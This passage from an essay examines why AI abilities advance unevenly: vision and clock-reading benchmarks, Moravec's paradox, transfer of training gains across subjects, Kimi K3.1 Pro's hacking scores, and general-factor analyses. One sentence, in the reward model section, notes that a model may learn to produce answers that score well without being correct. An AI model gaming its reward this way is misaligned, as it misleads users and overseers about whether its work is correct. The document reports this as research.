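This selection introduces its own bias in favour of people. Reviewers dropped every task on which they could not agree, and human test-takers would have been most likely to get those tasks wrong. Some of the 40-point gap must come from that, but it's hard to believe that all of it does, because the models also failed at plain matters of fact, such as an object's size or which way it is facing. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failures by cause and attributed 53% to misperceiving something visible, 41% to missing something that the scene implied, and only 5% to faulty reasoning.

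Better tools recovered some of the missing performance. Guo and colleagues ran several models on a subset of 388 tasks, using software that let the models re-examine the material over many steps. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8% to 51.3%, revealing a capability overhang of about 20 points that a user would not see by simply asking the question. Closing that gap took a median of 72 steps. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with tools, at 59.3%, still far below the human score.

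### Which gaps are closing

Reading clocks with hands has the most useful record, because the same benchmark has measured it for a year. Alek Safar launched ClockBench in September 2025, with 180 clock designs and 720 questions. The Decoder reported that people then read 89.1% of the clocks correctly, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3%. By March 2026 the best model was GPT-5.4, at 50.6%, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. Illingworth's *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol at 66.7% and people at 90.7% in mid-September, so the gap had shrunk from 76 percentage points to 24.

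That is still a large gap for a skill schoolchildren learn, and the models' errors were also large. Stanford HAI reports that people who misread a clock were off by a median of three minutes, while models were off by a median of one to three hours, too much to explain by a slightly misplaced hand. In one study the survey describes, researchers trained models further on 5,000 artificial clock images. The models improved on familiar styles but not on real photographs, distorted dials or thinner hands. A rising score on a fixed set of clocks may therefore overstate how well a model would read unfamiliar ones.

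Other gaps have narrowed too, some very quickly. Epoch AI tests whether models can find the mistake in a photograph of badly assembled furniture. The best score rose from 28% in November 2025 to about 80% in September 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026), though GPT-6 Astra was still too slow to guide someone through assembly as they worked. In the table, the first two rows compare the best models at two dates, and the others compare OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

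| Task | Earlier score | Later score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading clocks | 13.3% | 66.7% | 53 |
| Finding furniture-assembly mistakes | 28% | about 80% | 52 |
| Following a line (HumanSightBench) | 28.0% | 84.0% | 56 |
| Counting (HumanSightBench) | 10.7% | 27.5% | 17 |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense, all tasks | 30.0% | 53.6% | 24 |

The HumanSightBench rows may overstate Astra's improvement over Sol. If Su and colleagues screened their questions with models of Sol's generation, those questions would be unusually hard for Sol. But that would affect line-following and counting alike, so it can't easily explain why one improved so much more than the other. "Vision" is evidently too broad to be a single entry in a capability profile.

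On text-only tasks, models have closed at least one well-known gap with people. SimpleBench has more than 200 trick questions and everyday puzzles about space, time and social situations, on which nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. Its makers used to state on their website that people outperformed every model they had tested, including a version of Claude Fable that scored 81.9%, but they have since crossed that sentence out. Nine people are too few to establish exactly when models caught up, but questions of this sort no longer separate people from the best models.

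AI remains much further behind on physical tasks. Stanford HAI reported in 2026 that robots succeeded at 12% of household tasks, although they scored 89.4% on a simulated object-handling benchmark.

Counting is the visual weakness that most clearly persists. Another is social situations, which were the weakest of the four areas in Humanity's Sixth Sense for 21 of the 25 models. Astra got 46.1% of the social situations right, compared with 89.1% for people.

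Other weaknesses are specific to particular models. On the Sixth Sense questions about whether someone or something could reach a place, Astra scored 22%, while Claude Opus 5.5, which trailed it overall, scored 59%. These figures are rough because the benchmark averages only about 47 tasks per category, but the difference is large enough to take seriously. A user who chose Astra for its higher overall score would have picked the worse model for these questions.

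Errors in judging depth have been especially hard to fix. A flat picture can make two objects seem lined up when one is well behind the other, and models often conclude that they are. When Guo and colleagues gave models tools for a closer look, failures from missed details fell from 154 to 110 across the four combinations of model and software they compared, while depth failures fell only from 102 to 101.

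## Why do some abilities advance before others?

GPT-6 Astra solves research-level mathematics problems but misjudges whether two more books will fit on a shelf. Proposed explanations for such gaps include human evolution, the supply of training data, how easily a program can check the answers, and what developers choose to pay for. Several of these causes can affect the same ability, so they are hard to tell apart.

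### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but could barely match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that the senses and movement had evolved over a billion years, so people are superb at them and don't notice how difficult they are. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people have not yet mastered it, so human performance is easier for a machine to match.

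How long ago a skill evolved can't be the whole explanation, because basic communication is also old, and computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, adds that the skill must have made a large difference to survival and reproduction. Good eyesight helps an animal however well others see, but skill at communicating is of little use if the rest of its species is bad at it.

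Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, also argued that the genome is too small to specify the brain's connections. A human brain has around 100 trillion of them, and storing a value for each would take about 100 terabytes, while the genome holds less than one gigabyte. The genome can still specify the brain's layout and its way of learning. On this account, people inherit mostly a very good learning method for vision, and a machine with a worse method may be able to compensate with more data.

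The same reasoning suggests that the paradox seems strange because people tend to judge a task's difficulty by how much they differ at it. Nearly everyone can walk across a room and very few can prove new theorems, so theorems seem harder. But if evolution has pushed everyone towards the same high standard of walking, the small differences between people are a sign that a machine will struggle with it. Erdil therefore expected AI to take over a task early if the best people far outdo the typical person after equal training. Erdil's December 2024 list of such tasks included mathematics, abstract scientific work, software engineering and novel-writing. Car repair, plumbing and surgery were expected to come later.

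The fast progress in mathematics and software fits the evolutionary forecast, and so do the robots that managed only 12% of household tasks. But software also has plentiful training data and is easy to test, so its progress doesn't show that evolution is the cause. Clock reading is harder to explain by evolution. Clocks with hands are only a few centuries old, so evolution can't have prepared anyone to read them, yet models trailed people by 76 percentage points in 2025. The gap could be explained by an ancient skill at judging angles, but almost every task relies on some ancient skill, so an explanation that flexible predicts very little.

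The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox outright in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* because, he argues, nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring the brightness of an image, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. This selection could create the pattern by itself. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines, so the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated. If researchers discuss every task that is easy for one and hard for the other, but only a tenth of the rest, then 200 of the 220 tasks they discuss fit the paradox.

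Selection of this kind could explain why the paradox seems universal, but not why a particular ability lags. Narayanan's other example is a stronger objection to the paradox. Object recognition was a standard illustration of it until deep learning transformed the field around 2012. Vision's evolutionary age had not changed, but researchers could now run old ideas on graphics chips.

### Data and practice

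Language models had an early advantage in writing and programming because the internet is full of examples of both. There is no comparable record of what a mechanic feels and does by hand while repairing an engine. Erdil uses this difference in data, along with the fact that language evolved late, to explain why fluent chatbots came before autonomous robots.

Once developers had used most of the public web, further gains took more work. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, describes this work in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. To improve a model in one programming language or one area of medicine, developers may have to find or generate a large amount of text on it, clean it and remove duplicates. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build simulated environments where it can repeatedly practise a narrow set of tasks. Abilities then tend to improve in the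 order that developers work on them.

Ng notes that a typical person has read and practised far less than a model, yet can handle a wider range of tasks. More training examples don't always close this gap. For instance, the models trained on artificial clocks got no better at reading photographs of real ones.

### Answers that a program can check

A verifiable reward is a training signal that a program can check. In mathematics, a developer gives the model a problem with a known answer and has it write several solutions. A program awards 1 to each solution that ends in the right answer and 0 to the rest, and training makes the model more likely to produce solutions like the successful ones. For code, the program can run tests instead, so nobody has to read the solutions in either case.

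Easy checking matters because reinforcement learning needs so many attempts. The model may be told only whether a long solution was right or wrong, whereas a model that imitates a worked solution gets feedback on every word. *AI in 2025*, an editorial for an annual review of AI safety research, cites an estimate that reinforcement learning cuts the amount learned in each hour of training to between a thousandth and a millionth. Narayanan contrasts chess with law, where a model can't write millions of arguments and find out immediately which were good.

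For subjects like law, developers can instead train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its scores as the reward. The scores are only as reliable as those predictions, and the model being trained may learn to write answers that score well without being correct.

### What developers pay for

*AI in 2025* concluded that models had improved that year at some things developers explicitly worked on, such as coding, vision and benchmarks, but not hugely at everything else. This was partly because very large models were expensive to run for customers, and the review estimated that post-training was about 30 times more efficient than further pre-training. Developers therefore shifted spending from training on general text, which can improve many abilities together, towards training for particular tasks.

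*AI in 2025* also includes a small check on the results, which scores four models on ability scales defined by how rare each level is among people. The spread of a model's scores was 0.50 for GPT-3, 0.83 for GPT-4 and o1, and 0.89 for o3. About 11% of o3's abilities were worse than its predecessor's, while the other three models showed no declines. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but o3's declines fit the idea that developers were trading some abilities for others.

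It is hard to tell how much an ability advances because companies spend money on it and how much because its results are easy to check. A company may spend heavily on coding because customers want it, or because spending on coding produces visible gains.

### Reasoning from the task

If these causes determine which abilities come first, forecasters could use them to anticipate abilities that don't exist yet. Erdil (2025) makes this case in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, arguing that extrapolating past progress often works well for tasks that AI can already do passably but is a poor guide to tasks it can't do at all.

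Past forecasts support the second point. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne argued that what computers could do ultimately depended on whether programmers could write rules for every contingency. Deep learning then produced systems that perform tasks whose rules nobody knows. Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do omitted question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics, the abilities that stood out by 2025.

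Erdil's alternative starts from the human brain, which proves that a certain set of resources is enough. They are:

- about 10¹⁵ calculations per second to run;
- about 10²⁴ calculations for training, which is what a brain performs by the age of 30;
- as much data as a person meets in a lifetime;
- a learning method as good as the brain's.

Developers already have the first three for most tasks and lack only the method. AI should therefore reach human level first where it has much more data than a person and where the brain's methods are least refined. This reverses some common expectations. In a 2023 study, Eloundou and colleagues took a need for scientific skill as a sign that a job would resist automation by language models. Erdil drew the opposite conclusion, because evolution has had little time to refine scientific reasoning.

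Erdil also tried to estimate the timing, reasoning that humanity had so far used up to about 10³⁰ calculations to find better methods and that evolution can't have used more than 10⁴⁵. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall at any power of ten between the two, a thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the fifteen powers, giving a 20% chance of reaching it by then. Erdil halved this to 10% to allow for errors in the reasoning, then suggested the true figure was significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse method with more computation.

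The ranking of tasks is more useful than the date. The calculation assumes that the powers of ten are equally likely, which nobody knows, and a different assumption would give a very different figure. It also treats reaching human-level ability as one event, though the rest of Erdil's argument implies that AI will reach that level at different times on different tasks.

### A theory of uneven training effort

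Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, try to turn the role of training into mathematics. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers in many small steps. At each step, Shu and Wei measure how strongly the adjustment affects each ability, and express this as a share of the total across all abilities. Adding up an ability's shares over the whole of training, with larger steps counting for more, gives the effort W that it received. If G is the gain in an ability, Ḡ the average gain and m the number of abilities, then their measure of unevenness is:

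J = Σ(G − Ḡ)² ÷ m

This J differs from the jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues because it compares a model's gains with each other, without comparing them to people's abilities. A model that improves mostly at its weakest ability would have a high J, although its profile would be getting smoother.

The main theorem puts a floor under J:

J ≥ α² × (variance of W) − K

Here α is the least improvement that a unit of effort can produce, and K is a correction that shrinks as the training steps get smaller. Uneven effort would then guarantee uneven gains. By a second theorem, when total effort is fixed, giving more to one ability lowers the guaranteed minimum gain for the others, unless the abilities help each other.

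Shu and Wei assume that no training step harms any of the abilities under study, and that the improvement per unit of effort always stays between a minimum α and a maximum β. They therefore assume that effort leads to improvement, and their theorem adds only that uneven effort leads to uneven improvement.

Even this doesn't follow unless α and β are equal. Suppose training has two stages with one unit of effort in each. In the first, ability A gets 0.8 of the unit and B gets 0.2, and each unit of effort adds one point. In the second, A gets 0.35 and B gets 0.65, and each unit adds two points. A gains 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5 points and B gains 0.2 + 1.3 = 1.5. A received more effort in total (1.15 units against 0.85), but J is zero. The proof is wrong because it treats a minimum for each gain as a minimum for the differences between gains.

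Shu and Wei's predictions may be more valuable than their theorems. They expect, for example, that a larger model with the same narrow training goal will still have uneven abilities, and that adding an explicit goal for a neglected ability will revive it. They ran no experiments and acknowledge that results would depend on how researchers divide behaviour into abilities.

The theory also includes a term for the coupling between abilities, which is positive when changes that improve one ability tend to improve the other. With strong positive coupling, work on mathematics would also improve many other abilities, and a breakthrough in mathematics would be a sign of a general advance. The theory can't determine how strong the coupling is, so researchers have to measure it.

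### How far training gains spread

In the usual experiment, researchers train a model on one subject and test it on others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), only on mathematics. One version learned by imitating a larger model's worked solutions, and the other by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The table gives scores in per cent.

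| Test | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

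The two versions are almost equally good at competition mathematics, but imitation damaged several other abilities, while reinforcement learning mostly improved them. Someone who saw only the mathematics scores couldn't have told which version had advanced more broadly. Huan and colleagues found the same difference between the two methods when they examined over 20 published models.

Some of the apparent transfer may be shallow. Planning scores rose by more than 50 points under both methods, more than science or programming scores did, but the untrained model may have been bad at answering in the form the planning test required. Instruction following, which matters to nearly every user, barely changed even with reinforcement learning.

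Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion after comparing 18 published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, the models gained 2.87 points in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.19 points elsewhere, but results varied widely. One coding model gained 30 points in coding and lost 23 elsewhere, while a larger model from the same family gained about 25 points in coding and 24 elsewhere.

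Hu and colleagues then ran a controlled version with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. After training on 40,000 mathematics problems, its score rose 3.13 points in mathematics and fell 1.81 across the other subjects. Programming improved, but scores fell on a group of tests that included law, medicine and finance. The starting model had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger one, so the new training may have had less to draw out than in the untrained model that Huan and colleagues used. When they repeated the training with a different starting model, Hu and colleagues found that scores across the other subjects rose 1.41 points.

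In a more recent experiment, *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated the subject of training from the kind of reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time, using the same learning procedure throughout. One version was trained on mathematics, with a program checking its answers. Another was trained on open-ended conversation, with rewards from a reward model that was not given correct answers.

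| Test | Before training | Mathematics, checked answers | Conversation, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Training a model on mathematics raised its programming score by 24 points, though the training contained almost no programming. It also helped with open-ended requests, but far less than training on conversation did. A third model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, did about as well on open-ended requests as the model trained on mathematics, so adding more checkable questions wouldn't have closed the gap.

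The conversation column counts against the idea that mathematics advanced early because a program can check its answers, since training on conversation without answer-checking improved mathematics almost as much as training with it. This may not hold for harder problems, because the model trained with answer-checking scored somewhat higher on AIME (14.3% against 11.7%). Yin and colleagues also suggest that the reward model may have learned to recognise sound reasoning.

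Most of the gains in mathematics and programming were in place after 1,000 prompts. Training on so few prompts can hardly have taught the model to program. It probably drew out ability the model already had from pre-training. If so, part of the apparent transfer is the release of a capability overhang. But the trained versions also solved more AIME problems than the original model when each had 32 tries, so training improved more than their consistency.

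Experiments on narrower skills suggest that an obvious similarity between two tasks is a poor guide to whether training on one will improve the other. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) trained models to build search trees, a way of organising data, for items that vary along one dimension. This barely helped them build trees for items that vary along several dimensions, while training directly on those trees helped much more. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) found that training GPT-4.1 to predict one numerical property of materials cut its error on another from 16 to 7.9. But models with that training classified crystals no better than before.

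Transfer can also run mainly in one direction. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculated the minimum accuracy its method could guarantee in one subject after a model trained on another. Training on mathematics raised this minimum in every other subject, while training on database queries slightly lowered it in mathematics.

Variety in training seems to help gains carry over to new situations. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained models to act in simulated environments and found that they handled new tasks well in a familiar environment but were less reliable in unfamiliar environments. Training in several environments made the gains spread further. *Rufus-Air* (2026) trained a model on about 2,000 tasks, each with its own simulated database and software tools. The model gained 7.8 and 9.8 points on two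 separate tests of tool use, with no loss in mathematics, science or programming.

### The Kimi K3.1 Pro case

Controlled experiments like those on the Qwen models use models far smaller than the leading ones. A rare comparison on a very large model came in October 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, it has the same base as Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, but had much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. The model's ability to break into software grew as this training increased.

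Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general data it used between pre-training and post-training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It planned to let anyone download the model, so it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the software run code of the attacker's choosing.

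A version with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives Kimi K3's score as 33.3%. The full training therefore added 57.2 points, and the released version kept 47.7 of them, about five-sixths. The cut looks larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%.

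The most likely explanation for the difference in scores between the released version and Kimi K3 is that skills from general software work transfer to hacking. If hacking ability depended only on practice at hacking, the two scores should have been close. Breaking into a program requires reading unfamiliar code, using tools and persisting through failed attempts, all of which a model can practise on harmless tasks. Training a model to program well may therefore also make it good at hacking, even if the developer didn't intend that.

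Other explanations remain possible. Moonshot removed security material only from the later training, so Kimi K3 kept anything it had learned about security in pre-training. Practice on general tasks may have drawn out that knowledge instead of building a new ability from coding skill. Some security material may also have slipped through the filter, since ordinary code contains many fixes for security flaws.

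The 33.3% may also be a misleading starting point. British and American government evaluators found Kimi K3 well behind leading American models at attacking software. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the reason may be distillation, which means training on another model's outputs. If Kimi K3 was unusually weak at hacking for a model that programmed so well, some of the later gain was catching up, and a model without that weakness might gain much less from the same general training.

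Comparing one version trained with the security material and one trained without it can't show how much scores would vary between two identical training runs. It also doesn't test a model that keeps the security material but loses the general coding practice. Separating the two causes would take four versions, one for each combination of the two kinds of training, and several runs of each. That would be very expensive with nearly three trillion parameters, so researchers are more likely to try it on a small model first.

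## Do AI models have one general ability or several?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and in 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general intelligence explained this. AI models' scores are also correlated across tests, often more strongly than people's. If one ability explains the correlation, a model that makes a breakthrough in mathematics has probably improved at almost everything. But the correlation could also arise because developers have been working on many separate abilities at once, in which case the breakthrough may not indicate any improvement in the others.

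### One scale for models and tests

A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. Models of quite different ability can all score 0% on a hard benchmark or 100% on an easy one. To address this, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index rates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, which Epoch AI compares to rating chess players and chess puzzles.

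Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects the two ratings to a test score:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and e is about 2.718. If C equals D, the model should score 50%. The slope α controls how quickly the expected score changes as C moves away from D. Epoch illustrates this with two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4) but different slopes: WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and the ARC-AGI puzzles.

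| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The same ten-point improvement in a model adds 47 percentage points on one benchmark and 20 on the other. A large gain on a single test may therefore reflect how steeply that test's scores rise as models improve, more than a large advance in the model.

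A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. The results can be used to compare two models that were never run on the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places everything else relative to them.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They wrote that a single number can't really capture a model's capabilities and that they had chosen one for simplicity. Even so, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models. The ratings also accounted for 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on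 a logarithmic scale), compared with 62% for the typical single benchmark. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Newer models do better on both the ratings and time horizons, though, which explains part of the match.

The prediction errors also formed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its rating predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues took this as weak evidence that the companies were aiming at different abilities. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being excellent in its own field. A high ECI can also be misleading, because developers can train specifically for popular benchmarks. Epoch AI cites some evidence that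 this is more common among models that anyone can download.

The mathematics and software scores given earlier for GPT-6 Astra came from versions of the index that each use benchmarks from only one field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with a general index of 160. These versions can show a model's specialities, but not whether mathematics and software are advancing at the same rate, because Epoch scales them all to rise at the pace of the general index. They would rise together even if one field were improving much faster.

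### How closely the scores agree

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between benchmarks to see how far they agree. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put models in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's coding score was therefore almost as good a guide to its rank in mathematics as to its rank on another coding test.

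Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. METR's tests cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Two benchmarks that include only recent models could more easily rank them differently. Some pairs of benchmarks also had as few as five models in common, which is very little data for a correlation.

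Another way to look for a shared ability is principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much as possible of the variance, a statistical measure of how much the models differ. The second is uncorrelated with the first and captures as much as possible of what is left. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from November 2025, found that the first component captured about half the variance. Every benchmark had a positive weight in it, so a higher score on any benchmark raised a model's score on the component. A component like this, which accounts for much of the variation across many benchmarks, is called a general factor.

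A large first component is mostly the correlations in another form. If n benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component's share of the variance is:

share = (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

The first principal component explains 10% of the variance in standardized scores across ten uncorrelated benchmarks, and 55% if every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.5. Strong correlations therefore already imply a dominant component, so finding one adds little evidence that a single ability exists.

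The size of the component also depends on the tests. Agent benchmarks test models on multi-step tasks in which they use software tools. *Messier* (2026) found that one dimension explained 54.8% of the variance among 55 models on five groups of these benchmarks, and that it took three dimensions to explain 80%. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), one dimension explained 73.7% of the variance among eight models on 54 agent benchmarks when all eight ran in the same supporting software. When the comparison included other supporting software, the first dimension's share fell to 67.1%, and a second dimension, which reflected the choice of software, explained 10.1%. An apparent second ability in the models may therefore come partly from their supporting software.

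Epoch's own second component was harder to name. Models that scored high on it tended to do better at office tasks, operating a computer and building factories in the game Factorio, while models that scored low tended to do better at understanding videos, predicting simple physics from pictures and solving the hardest FrontierMath problems. Epoch called it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI.

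Claudiness was barely larger than a component that random data might produce. Epoch also filled in missing scores using the results of similar models, which could make the data look tidier than they are. But *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which covered 84 models and 133 benchmarks, found something similar. All but two benchmarks correlated positively with its first dimension. The second had coding at one end and competition mathematics at the other, and the older Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet ranked above GPT-5.5 on it. The match is imperfect, because tasks that involve searching for information were at the same end as mathematics. Finding a similar split in a much larger set of benchmarks still makes it less likely that Claudiness was an accident.

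### Deep or contingent?

Epoch offers two explanations for the general factor. In one, which it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only improve a model by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything.

The rise of language models is the best historical support for the deep explanation. Developers trained them only to predict the next piece of text, using loosely selected web pages, and the models went on to beat specialised systems at one language task after another without a separate team working on each. The deep explanation also accounts for the small difference between 0.68 and 0.79, since benchmarks in different categories would all be measuring much the same thing.

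In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers have to improve each one separately. The scores rise together because customers want models that can do everything, and developers have enough money to work on everything at once. AI has looked like this before, with AlphaGo, which was better than any person at the board game Go but could do nothing else.

Developers' behaviour fits the contingent world. They spend heavily on specialised training material for particular industries, which would make little sense if improving one ability improved them all. Anthropic concentrated on coding and on tasks where models act independently, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch thinks Claudiness is only weak evidence for this explanation. The benefits of specialised training might still spread widely, as they did in some of the experiments described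 earlier.

Correlations between test scores can't show whether a model has one general ability or several, because either could produce the same scores. Suppose a developer releases a new model every year, and its scores in mathematics and translation both rise by 20 points each time. The cause could be one improving ability or two separate teams, each working on one subject. If there are two teams and the developer closes the translation team after the third model, translation scores could stall while mathematics scores keep rising at the same pace.

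| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4, without the translation team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep world: mathematics | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Deep world: translation | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Contingent world: mathematics | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Contingent world: translation | 20 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

In both worlds, the two skills are perfectly correlated across the first three models. Only the fourth model distinguishes the two worlds, and real developers rarely close a team to run this test. Training experiments, and cases such as Moonshot's removal of security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro, are therefore more informative for this question than any number of leaderboards.

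Psychologists had the same argument about people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes the general factor, a statistical regularity in test scores, from the claim that a single mental capacity causes it. Godfrey Thomson accepted the regularity but rejected that explanation, arguing in 1916 that each test draws on many small abilities and that scores correlate because different tests share some of them.

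A simple calculation illustrates Thomson's idea. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated skills that all vary equally, and each test adds up a random 50 of them. Two tests will share about 25 skills, so their correlation will be about 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5. By the formula above, the first component of ten such tests will account for about 55% of the variance, even though the example includes no general ability. That is close to what Epoch found for models and within the 40–60% that Krakauer gives as typical for people.

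Thomson's account falls between Epoch's two worlds. If tasks can share skills, neither world seems to me a complete description.

 Practising one task would improve others to the extent that they use the same skills, which fits the patchy results of the training experiments.

Epoch suggests testing a wide range of models on something unusual that no developer has trained for. If the results still followed the general factor, that would be evidence for the deep world. Such a test is hard to find because outsiders don't know what the training data contained. Benchmarks on which the leading models do badly also attract the most attention, so the unusual tests people hear about are a biased sample.

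### Zhu's two tests

In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) of the University of Oxford looked for separate abilities in benchmark scores that the company Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026. Zhu wanted to know whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work, measure anything that academic benchmarks don't. One economic benchmark, GDPval, compares the quality of models' professional work, and another has models carry out banking procedures.

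Zhu set the hypotheses and pass marks before analyzing the data. The dataset initially had 548 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Removing those with too few scores left 421 configurations and twelve benchmarks, four of them economic. The main results come from the only 96 configurations that had all twelve scores. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79.

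Zhu then used factor analysis, which resembles principal component analysis but considers only the variation that benchmarks share. The first of three extracted factors accounted for 74.5% of this shared variation. Models' release dates accounted for about half of the differences in their scores on that factor.

Zhu then removed the effect of release date by calculating, for each benchmark, the score expected from a model's date and keeping only the difference between the actual and expected scores. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 points to 59.6%. Zhu reported this as a failure because the pass mark was a drop of 15 points. The narrow miss matters little, because the 95% interval ran from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7. Counting each model once, instead of once per setting, gave a drop of 24.1 points.

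Even a large drop would be hard to interpret. Newer models are better, so adjusting for release date removes genuine progress along with any coincidence of timing. A general factor that remains after the adjustment need not come from one ability, because the richest developers may have done more work on every skill than others releasing models in the same month.

In the structural test, the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own after the adjustment. Zhu kept a factor only if it was larger than random data would usually produce, and only one was. The economic benchmarks did group together when Zhu extracted three factors anyway, but that rule did not justify extracting three. The choice of rule strongly affects how many factors a study finds. Zhu notes that Burnell and colleagues found three factors in an earlier set of models and Maimon and colleagues found eight in another.

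The predictive test had a different result. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks, using either their plain average or three factors. With ridge regression, a method that fits straight-line relationships, the average accounted for 77.1% of the variation and the three factors for 80.8%. The three factors reduced the squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where always guessing the benchmark's mean score would give an error of about 1. The improvement was therefore small but probably real. The error also fell on the eight non-economic benchmarks, by an average of 0.048.

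The result reversed with tree-based methods, which sort models into groups using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a factor score is above a certain level. Using three factors instead of the average increased the error by 0.23 for one of these methods and 0.18 for the other. Zhu gives more weight to the straight-line methods because they predicted better throughout. That is reasonable, since 96 configurations are few for a method that keeps dividing them into smaller groups. But a finding that depends on the choice of method is weak evidence that models have several abilities.

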